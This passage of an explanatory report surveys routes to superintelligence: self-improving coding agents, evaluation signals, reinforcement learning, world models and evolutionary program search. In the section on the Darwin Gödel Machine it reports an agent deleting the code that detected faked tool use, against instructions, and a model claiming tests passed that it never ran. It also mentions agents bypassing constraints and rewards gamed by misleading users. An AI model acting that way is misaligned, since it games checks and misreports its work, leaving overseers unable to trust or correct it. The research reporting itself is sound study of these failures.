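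Some of the measured gain was probably luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Picking the best of many agents on a small test favours agents that happen to do well on those particular tasks.

Some improvements carried over to other language models. When run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini did only slightly better than the initial agent when both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 33.3% against 32.0%. Switching the initial agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score more than 80 rounds of self-editing with o3-mini had.

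The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the language model that provides most of its intelligence, which seriously limits this route. It also can't change its archive, its rule for choosing parents or its benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite the code that trains the model, but testing each change would then take far more computing power. Self-editing works on a small scale, so the route counts as partly demonstrated.

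### How an agent gamed its score

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of using a tool. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

The researchers added hidden markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2.0 by avoiding this and using real tools.

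One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results without being detected. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-editing, and agents cheated more often when it was visible.

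A Gödel machine could not have deleted the markers without first proving that doing so would raise its utility. But if its utility function had been based on the marker count, it could have proved this, and the proof requirement would not have prevented the deletion.

### The successors

Later systems have changed parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. In the 2026 conference paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. This undermines the earlier system's assumption that an agent better at coding tasks will also be better at editing itself. Their machine instead rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants can become a favoured parent.

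Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, without a separate round of evolution beforehand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to make modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several fields. SIA changes both its code and the language model's weights, which *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports worked better than changing the code alone.

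These are still exceptions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* surveyed 45 systems and found that the procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) had criticised this rigidity a year earlier in *Position*, arguing that a truly self-improving agent must be able to assess its own learning methods and change them when they stop working.

Sakana AI has set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo. It wants AI agents to write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, using far less computing power than the largest American and Chinese companies use. So far this is only a plan. The company has already seen self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, as well as "agents that find shortcuts around the constraints they were given". It calls these failures the field's central engineering problem.

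### The evaluation problem

Any self-improving program needs a signal for choosing which changes to keep, and it can become only as good as that signal allows. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found this limit throughout the field.

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed outside test, and its progress eventually levels off. An open-ended system also changes the test or its own method of improving, and nothing outside it stays fixed. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, because people chose its benchmarks and it can't alter them, although its creators call its search "open-ended".

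The survey ranks signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Running the code comes next, though a program can pass every test and still be wrong. AI judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable. The more reliable signals generally cover fewer tasks.

In one experiment in the survey, researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. Without any outside signal, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly just reworded what they had written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them to add new information again.

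Developers have mostly kept to tasks with reliable feedback. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that 69% of the systems it surveyed improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers. This makes progress easy to measure, but such targets cover a narrow range of tasks, and a superintelligent system is meant to outperform people at nearly everything.

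A higher score also doesn't show that improvement is recursive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 114 studies up to mid-October in which an AI system ran an improvement loop and the researchers claimed a gain. In 90 of them, the researchers called their system recursively self-improving. To test that claim, they would have to compare the system with one whose improver stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues did. Otherwise, the gain might come entirely from trying many changes and keeping the best.

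A program will eventually master a fixed test or learn to cheat on it, but a program that can change the test might make it easier. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system in the survey, is designed to avoid both outcomes by evolving the agents and their evaluators together. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this works or only moves the problem to the evaluator, which also needs a signal to improve against. Even with a perfect evaluator, a system could keep getting better at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

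In one encouraging case from the survey, an automated system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving the post-training of a language model with 30 billion weights, without human involvement. It came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept rising while its results on the outside target stayed flat. The system could detect this mismatch only because it had an outside result to compare with, and it began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate.

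## Agents that learn from experience and world models

Some prominent researchers expect AI trained mainly on human text to stall before it reaches superintelligence, however much computing power it gets. They want machines to learn more as animals do, by acting and observing what happens. One approach relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The other, led by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, relies on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. Start-ups have raised over a billion dollars for each approach. These approaches have produced superhuman game players and robots that can do short tasks, but nothing close to a general intelligence.

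### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for reinforcement learning. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, helped found the field. They say that imitating people can reproduce much of human competence, but that the training data doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found yet. Human text is also running short. The data an agent gets from experience improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would.

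Today's language models mostly carry little from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years. A health assistant might follow a user's sleep and activity for a year and learn which advice worked. Its reward would come from measured results, whereas a language model's reward often comes from a person judging an answer before its effects are known. Such agents could also develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

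Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The large AI companies have since adopted part of this programme and now spend heavily on reinforcement learning for code and mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether an agent must keep changing its weights after release, and whether it should start from human text at all.

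Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes furthest in avoiding human text. It uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. The public evidence for its approach still comes mostly from the results of Silver's earlier systems in games.

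Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to work on agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they describe their target as a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the standard example of learning from experience. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

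The program then checks these guesses by looking ahead. It runs hundreds of simulations from the current position, and at each turn a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The formula makes the search favour good moves but still try the others. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with Q = 0.3 and P = 0.5 that it has tried 60 times scores 0.38. A less promising move with Q = 0.1 and P = 0.2 that it has tried only three times scores 0.60, so the search tries that move next.

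AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way and then trains its network on every position. Apart from a small term that limits the size of the weights, the penalty is

(z − v)² − Σ π log *p*

Here z is the game's final result, π is the share of the search's attempts that went to each move, and *p* is the probability the network gave that move. The network thus learns to predict the winner and to immediately guess the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

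The version of AlphaZero that DeepMind published in 2018 played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after about four hours. A person playing non-stop at an hour per game would need about 5,000 years to play as many.

The loop worked so well because chess has a perfect simulator. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so a computer can look 20 moves ahead without any error about what the moves do, using very little computation. The reward is also clear, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. Formal mathematics has an exact simulator too, since a proof checker such as Lean determines what each step does. Sutton uses this to explain why AI has done well there.

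Most work outside games and proofs is open-ended and has no precise reward. Silver and Sutton admit that this kind of agent never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

### Predicting without pixels

If nobody can supply a simulator, an agent might learn one. The idea predates AI: in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out actions before taking them. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, traces today's research to Craik. It also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. LeCun defines the term fairly narrowly. He told a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging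 ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

A language model can give good answers without having a world model. In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. It gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when asked to make a detour, which suggests it had learned common sequences of turns without a coherent map. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun thinks language models are a dead end.

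One way to build a world model is to predict the next frames of a video pixel by pixel. But much of what a camera records is unpredictable. In a film of a car passing a tree, only the car's future position matters for planning, but a model that predicts every pixel must also predict how each leaf will move. No model can do this accurately, so it either uses its capacity to make up the leaves' movement or blurs them.

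LeCun's alternative, from 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor takes the present representation and an action, and training lowers the

distance between Predictor(Encoder(now), action) and Encoder(next)

The encoder can leave out the leaves because training doesn't require the model to redraw them. But it could also leave out everything, by turning every image into the same list of numbers. The predictor would then always be right, and the model would be useless. Developers therefore add a constraint that spreads out the representations of different images.

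*RoboJEPA* (2026) explains that the system plans by first encoding an image of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It then samples many sequences of actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and scores each sequence by how close that representation is to the goal's. It samples again around the best sequences, and after several rounds the robot carries out only the first action of the best one. Then it observes the result and plans again.

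Planning is also faster when a world model leaves out the pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, reports that one such system takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes with pixels. A task of ten actions would then take under three minutes of planning instead of about 40.

### From Minecraft to robot arms

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an agent that learns a compressed model of its environment from its own experience and then practises in sequences that the model generates. The researchers tested it in Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. The agent had no human demonstrations and received only a small reward for each of 12 milestones. It found diamonds within 100 million steps of real play.

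The clearest demonstration on robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from LeCun's former employer, Meta. The researchers first trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, which shows how things move but not what a robot's actions would cause. The model then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Afterward, robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place objects when given only images of the goal, although the model had no training in those laboratories and no reward for the task.

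Two systems from October 2026 go further. *RoboJEPA* keeps the video encoder fixed and enlarges the predictor to billions of weights. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the whole system together. It generates likely actions and tests them with its own predictions, much as AlphaZero uses search to check the moves its network proposes. Compared with earlier JEPAs, LeWAM planned 32 times faster and raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve physical contact. On long tasks the rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so it still failed more than half the time. On tasks that only require imitating demonstrations, it was about as good as established methods.

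Companies developing world models have produced fewer results. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September one of its vice presidents said it was in a "research and building phase". World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has demonstrated a tool that creates explorable virtual environments. However, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, finds no focused product in the company's demonstrations.

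### Why long predictions fail

A learned simulator is never exact, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. If an error grows by 10% at every step, it is about 2.6 times as large after ten steps and 117 times as large after fifty. Replanning after every action helps, because the system starts again from what the camera shows. But the system still has to predict far enough ahead to choose the right first action.

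DreamerV3 predicts only 15 steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward that will follow, much as AlphaZero uses its value *v* to estimate the outcome without playing out the rest of the game. The agent can learn this estimate only from rewards it has received, so the rewards for the 12 milestones in Minecraft mattered a good deal.

In July 2026 the developer Benjamin Bai trained a small JEPA on the video game *Super Mario Bros* and used it to plan towards a picture of the goal. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) reports that the model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and moved Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby targets. However, Mario could not reliably jump the first major obstacle or reach a distant goal. Such planning is difficult partly because looking more like the goal is a poor measure of progress. For example, a person who wants to leave a room may have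 to walk away from a window that shows the outside to get to the door.

People avoid the problem by planning in large steps. Someone arranging a trip thinks about booking a flight and getting to the airport, without predicting each movement of their legs. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned models of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with them, so Sutton's claim that no AI has ever done this is too strong. Javed's narrower claim that no system plans with large steps it has discovered for itself is more defensible.

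### Rewards for tasks without a score

Silver and Sutton think the world is full of signals that an agent could use as rewards, such as exam results, energy use and heart rates. They contrast these with a human expert's advance judgement, which limits the agent to strategies the expert can already appreciate. Human opinion can still serve as a reward if it comes after the event, as when someone rates a cake after eating it rather than a chef judging it from the recipe.

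Any single measurement can be a poor guide to whether a user's goal has been met. For example, a drug that slows the heart would lower a user's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward with two levels. A neural network selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the network over time. A little human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

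This makes the user's satisfaction the real target, and an agent can raise satisfaction by pleasing or misleading people. The correction works only if users notice the fault before it does much harm. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, agents removed the code meant to catch them cheating. Silver and Sutton accept that their scheme doesn't guarantee alignment.

Some rewards also arrive too late for an agent to learn much from them. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that a science agent working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. Those levels change over years and for many reasons, so the agent could hardly tell whether its own work had made a difference.

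### Learning without forgetting

An agent that learns from a lifelong stream of experience has to keep updating its weights, but a neural network stores many skills in the same weights. Adjusting them to fit one new example can damage other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid this by collecting data from many users and training on a large, varied batch. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model this way. The method works well for knowledge that all users share, but it is a clumsy way to teach one agent something specific.

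Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the system would also learn. Most weights would barely change, which would protect old knowledge, while a few would change quickly. A second technique, continual backpropagation, keeps adding units with random weights to counter the opposite problem, in which a network trained for a long time loses its ability to learn anything new.

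These methods have not yet been shown to work at the scale of a leading language model. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply them to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the start of its training. Language models can, however, look up notes and past conversations without changing any weights. Genewein and colleagues count better memory and continual learning among the likely extensions of today's approach. If they are right, overcoming this barrier would not require a new approach.

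### The pace of the real world

DreamerV3's 100 million steps equal about 58 days of continuous Minecraft at normal speed. A thousand robots that pooled their data could collect as many steps in under an hour and a half. Training on video first can also reduce the amount of robot data needed, as suggested by V-JEPA 2, which used 62 hours. Neither approach helps when the experiment itself is slow, as in a drug trial, and Silver and Sutton think this could naturally slow self-improvement.

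Simulators would be faster, but Sutton and Javed regard human-made ones as a dead end. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or program that every simulation leaves out something important. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences from real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. He is objecting to the amount of engineering work, which doesn't show that simulation fails, and AI that writes good code would greatly reduce that work.

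### The abstraction barrier

A deeper objection to learning from text is Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction barrier", the proposal that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. In Genewein and colleagues' account, people did the hard part of science when they extracted concepts such as force from raw observation and tested them over centuries, whereas language models receive those concepts ready-made. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

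Silver and Sutton propose that AI learn from experience, but Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) summarises the objection as circularity, meaning that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they are supposed to generate. If Lerchner is right, adding cameras and rewards to a computer might not be enough for it to discover such concepts.

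AlphaZero seems to count against that stronger claim. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network in 2023 for chess concepts that people didn't have, and taught some of them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and few would call it an experiencing agent. A defender of Lerchner could answer that people had supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, so the program only built on basic concepts it had been given. But by that reasoning almost no discovery by a computer would count, since a person always chooses the form of its input.

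The narrower claim, that training on human concepts limits a system to those concepts, is easier to compare with the mathematics of 2026. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Human experts had the same concepts but had not found these proofs. Recombining human concepts can therefore take a system beyond the best people in at least some fields, so a system limited to those concepts might still become superintelligent.

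The proofs don't show whether the systems formed new concepts, because a proof checker tests whether an argument is valid, not whether its ideas are new. Better evidence would be a definition that an AI introduced and that mathematicians then found useful for other problems. Even that would be little evidence about learning from text alone, because developers also train today's models by reinforcement learning, often with proof checkers supplying the reward, and that training is already a form of experience.

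The proofs also don't address physics. A computer can check a mathematician's idea, but a new concept of matter or disease has to hold up in experiments. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". They argue that if superintelligence depends on such concepts, the speed of laboratory work could limit its growth, however fast the system runs.

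## Recreating evolution by computer

Even an agent that learns only from its own experience starts with a network and a learning rule that people designed. Biological evolution produced the human brain without a designer, through random variation and natural selection, so a large enough search on a computer might produce intelligence too. Nobody has anywhere near the computing power to rerun evolution in full, and nobody knows how much of it a better search could skip. A much narrower form of evolutionary search, in which language models rewrite programs and a scoring program picks the best, already saves Google computing power.

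### The argument from evolution

David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument from evolution can support two conclusions. One is that intelligence isn't too hard a problem, so engineers could solve it by some other method. The other is that engineers could copy evolution's method and run a similar search on fast computers. Both assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

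Evolution is also evidence only that human-level intelligence can arise this way. A computer search might go further because it wouldn't be limited by skull size or food supply, but the history of life doesn't show how much harder that would be.

### How lucky was evolution?

The fact that humans evolved may not, by itself, be evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, every civilisation that exists will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

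Whether human evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. They learn nothing about the coin from being alive, so they should put heads at 50%. Under the rival self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence that many people exist, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

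The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by about 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about nature with so little observation. Under the self-sampling assumption, humanity's existence is equally consistent with intelligence being easy or hard to evolve, so only other evidence can show which is true.

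Some of that evidence comes from other animals. Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was, so steps that evolved more than once are better evidence of what evolution can easily repeat. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was therefore probably not a fluke. But the common ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very unlikely to evolve, and human-level intelligence has appeared only once.

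The timing of human evolution provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* "hard steps" in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is

*f*^*n*

Humans appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. If evolving intelligence required seven hard steps, each very improbable, the chance of finishing that early would be 0.8^7, or 21%. With twenty steps, it would be about 1%. Evolution therefore probably didn't need dozens of hard steps, and under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

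The model limits the number of lucky steps but not how lucky each one was, so intelligence could still be extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter, who developed this kind of reasoning, thought it probably is, because if intelligence evolved easily, it would most likely have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. For AI, it matters most which stages of evolution required luck. Engineers don't have to reinvent the living cell, so luck at that stage would weaken the argument only a little, much less than luck in the evolution of brains would.

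### What a full rerun would cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate of the computation that evolution performed. She counted the activity of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Cotra's estimate covers about 600 million years and treats the average animal as something like a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 operations a second. Animals with larger brains add little to the total because they are much rarer. All the humans alive today perform about as much computation as all the nematodes, but humans did not exist for most of that period.

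Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead, estimating about 10^24 in insects and 10^25 in all animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take thousands of times more. They calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Over the year, that is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations, so Cotra's figure is towards the low end.

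The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 operations. If the largest runs have since grown fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues report, they now use around 10^27, equivalent to two or three minutes of animal evolution. Matching all of it would take another 23 years at the same rate, but much of that growth comes from rising spending. If spending stayed flat, it would take nearly 80 years at the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar.

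Cotra didn't think AI developers would need this much computation. By her count, AlphaStar used as much as evolution did in a hundredth of a second, which should have made it no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She estimated a chance of about 90% that a budget of around 10^41 operations or less could train an AI that transforms the economy, even with 2020 methods, and only a 10% chance that evolution was the best guide to the amount required.

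### The missing environment

The 10^41 figure covers only the computation inside nervous systems. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) includes the objection that neurons fire in response to an animal's surroundings, so a simulation has to compute those surroundings too. The objection is strongest against a literal rerun of evolution. Cotra used the figure more loosely, as a guess at how much computation training would take if human methods were only about as efficient as natural selection.

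Simulating the environment down to its particles would be infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate it, but Shulman and Bostrom note that repeating the important developments might then take millions of years, because real bodies can't run faster than real time. They think a simpler artificial world, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature, though nobody has shown how simple such a world could be.

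A directed search could also avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and much of evolution involves other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Populations grow as large as their food supply allows, even if a search for intelligence would need fewer animals, and a promising animal may die by accident.

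Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A cut of 5 would bring Cotra's figure down to 10^36 operations, a billion times as many as today's largest training runs use. A cut of 10 would bring it down to 10^31, ten thousand times as many, which could be affordable within a decade if training runs kept growing fourfold a year. Intelligence may also be a rare outcome of evolution. If only one in a million planets with life produces it, a faithful rerun would need about a million attempts.

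### AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed using evolution's general strategy without simulating its history. Clune (2019) writes in *AI-GAs* that most researchers try to invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, assuming that someone will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. He would rather build an "AI-generating algorithm", which starts simple and learns how to produce general intelligence. Learned features had already replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and he expected the same to happen to the methods AI systems use to learn.

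An AI-generating algorithm has to search for a network architecture, a learning rule, and training environments. Researchers have had some success with each.

Architecture search was the most advanced of these approaches in 2019. An automated search had found a network that set the record on ImageNet, an image recognition test for which researchers had spent years refining designs by hand.

The strongest result for learning rules came from Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, who published *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* in *Nature* in 2025. They had a population of agents learn many games while a second network controlled how the agents updated themselves, and they adjusted that network so that the agents earned more reward. One resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games, where 1 is human level, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art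 reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This beat the rules that people had designed. Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to discover it, and a rule discovered in a wider range of environments was stronger still. The agents had learned to predict useful things that nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

Clune considers the search for environments the hardest and least studied part. In his first attempt, a program called POET evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. It gradually changed the courses and regularly tested each walker on the others' courses. Some walkers mastered courses that they could not learn from scratch, because the skills they needed had first developed on other courses.

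Nobody has combined the three searches into a system that produces general intelligence. In 2019, Clune thought this approach would probably produce it before hand-built AI did, though he was very unsure. So far the hand-built approach is ahead, since today's leading models use the transformer, which people designed, and learn mostly from text that people wrote.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary search to ordinary computer programs. A user describes the problem, supplies a working program, and writes an evaluator that can score any new version. The system then repeats a short cycle:

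1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. Good programs go into a database, from which the system draws the next prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that, in biological terms, the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator determines which programs are fit. A fast model produces many suggestions, and a stronger one produces fewer but better ones.

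If the system kept only the highest scorers, its programs would soon all look alike. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. The system can evolve several populations separately, like animals on different islands, or it can keep the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one. Either remedy gives a mediocre program with an unusual approach a chance to evolve into a better one.

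The system has made Google's own computing more efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The system also made one important piece of the code used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. Because that piece accounts for only about a twentieth of the work, total training time fell by 1%.

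AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices since 1969. On more than 50 open math problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made the system generally available to customers in July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*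 (November 2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush described using teams of agents and formal proof to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

### Better mutations, same need for a score

Random changes almost always break a program. Typing at random from 90 symbols would produce a particular 20-character line about once in 10^39 attempts. A language model has learned from vast amounts of code what working programs look like, so most of its suggestions at least make sense. It can also use what is known about similar changes, which Shulman and Bostrom list among the things natural selection cannot do. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from Sakana AI, has solved hard optimisation problems after trying only 150 programs.

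This efficiency, however, depends on a model that learned, through a large training run, from programs people had already written. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a search can take little computation when it starts from human knowledge, but it does not show how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence from almost nothing. AlphaEvolve is in daily use, but it evolves algorithms for tasks that people have set, whereas a rerun of evolution, which remains a thought experiment, would have to produce a mind.

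AlphaEvolve also works only where a program can score the results, and a good scoring program can be hard to write. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules needed to guide it to valid solutions.

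Even a precise score can mislead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and rescored some of the programs on hidden tests from programming contests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones.

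### Keeping a search inventive

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, but computer searches tend to stop producing anything new much sooner. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of the lines of code that a system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common edit was to adjust a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Each run had 100 rounds, but on the mathematical tasks the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting one, and most of the other attempts did not contribute to it. The repeated code suggests that the searches were stalling, although these runs were short and longer ones might recover.

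A fixed score is part of the problem, since a search can't improve any further once it reaches the maximum. Rewarding novelty instead keeps the search going, but it can produce endless results that are new and useless, as a program that draws random patterns does. An open-ended search needs some measure of which new results are worth building on, and nobody knows how to write one that keeps working indefinitely. Language models can judge what seems interesting, but they learned that from people and may overlook ideas unlike any that people have had.

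In nature, organisms create new problems for one another. Trees made climbing useful, and faster prey favoured faster predators. Sakana AI and MIT tried to reproduce such an arms race in Digital Red Queen, where language models write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Complex strategies emerged, but separate lines of programs also arrived at similar solutions, a pattern called convergent evolution. An arms race can therefore keep getting harder without becoming more varied. It also needn't favour intelligence, since parasites and immune systems have competed for hundreds of millions of years without becoming intelligent.

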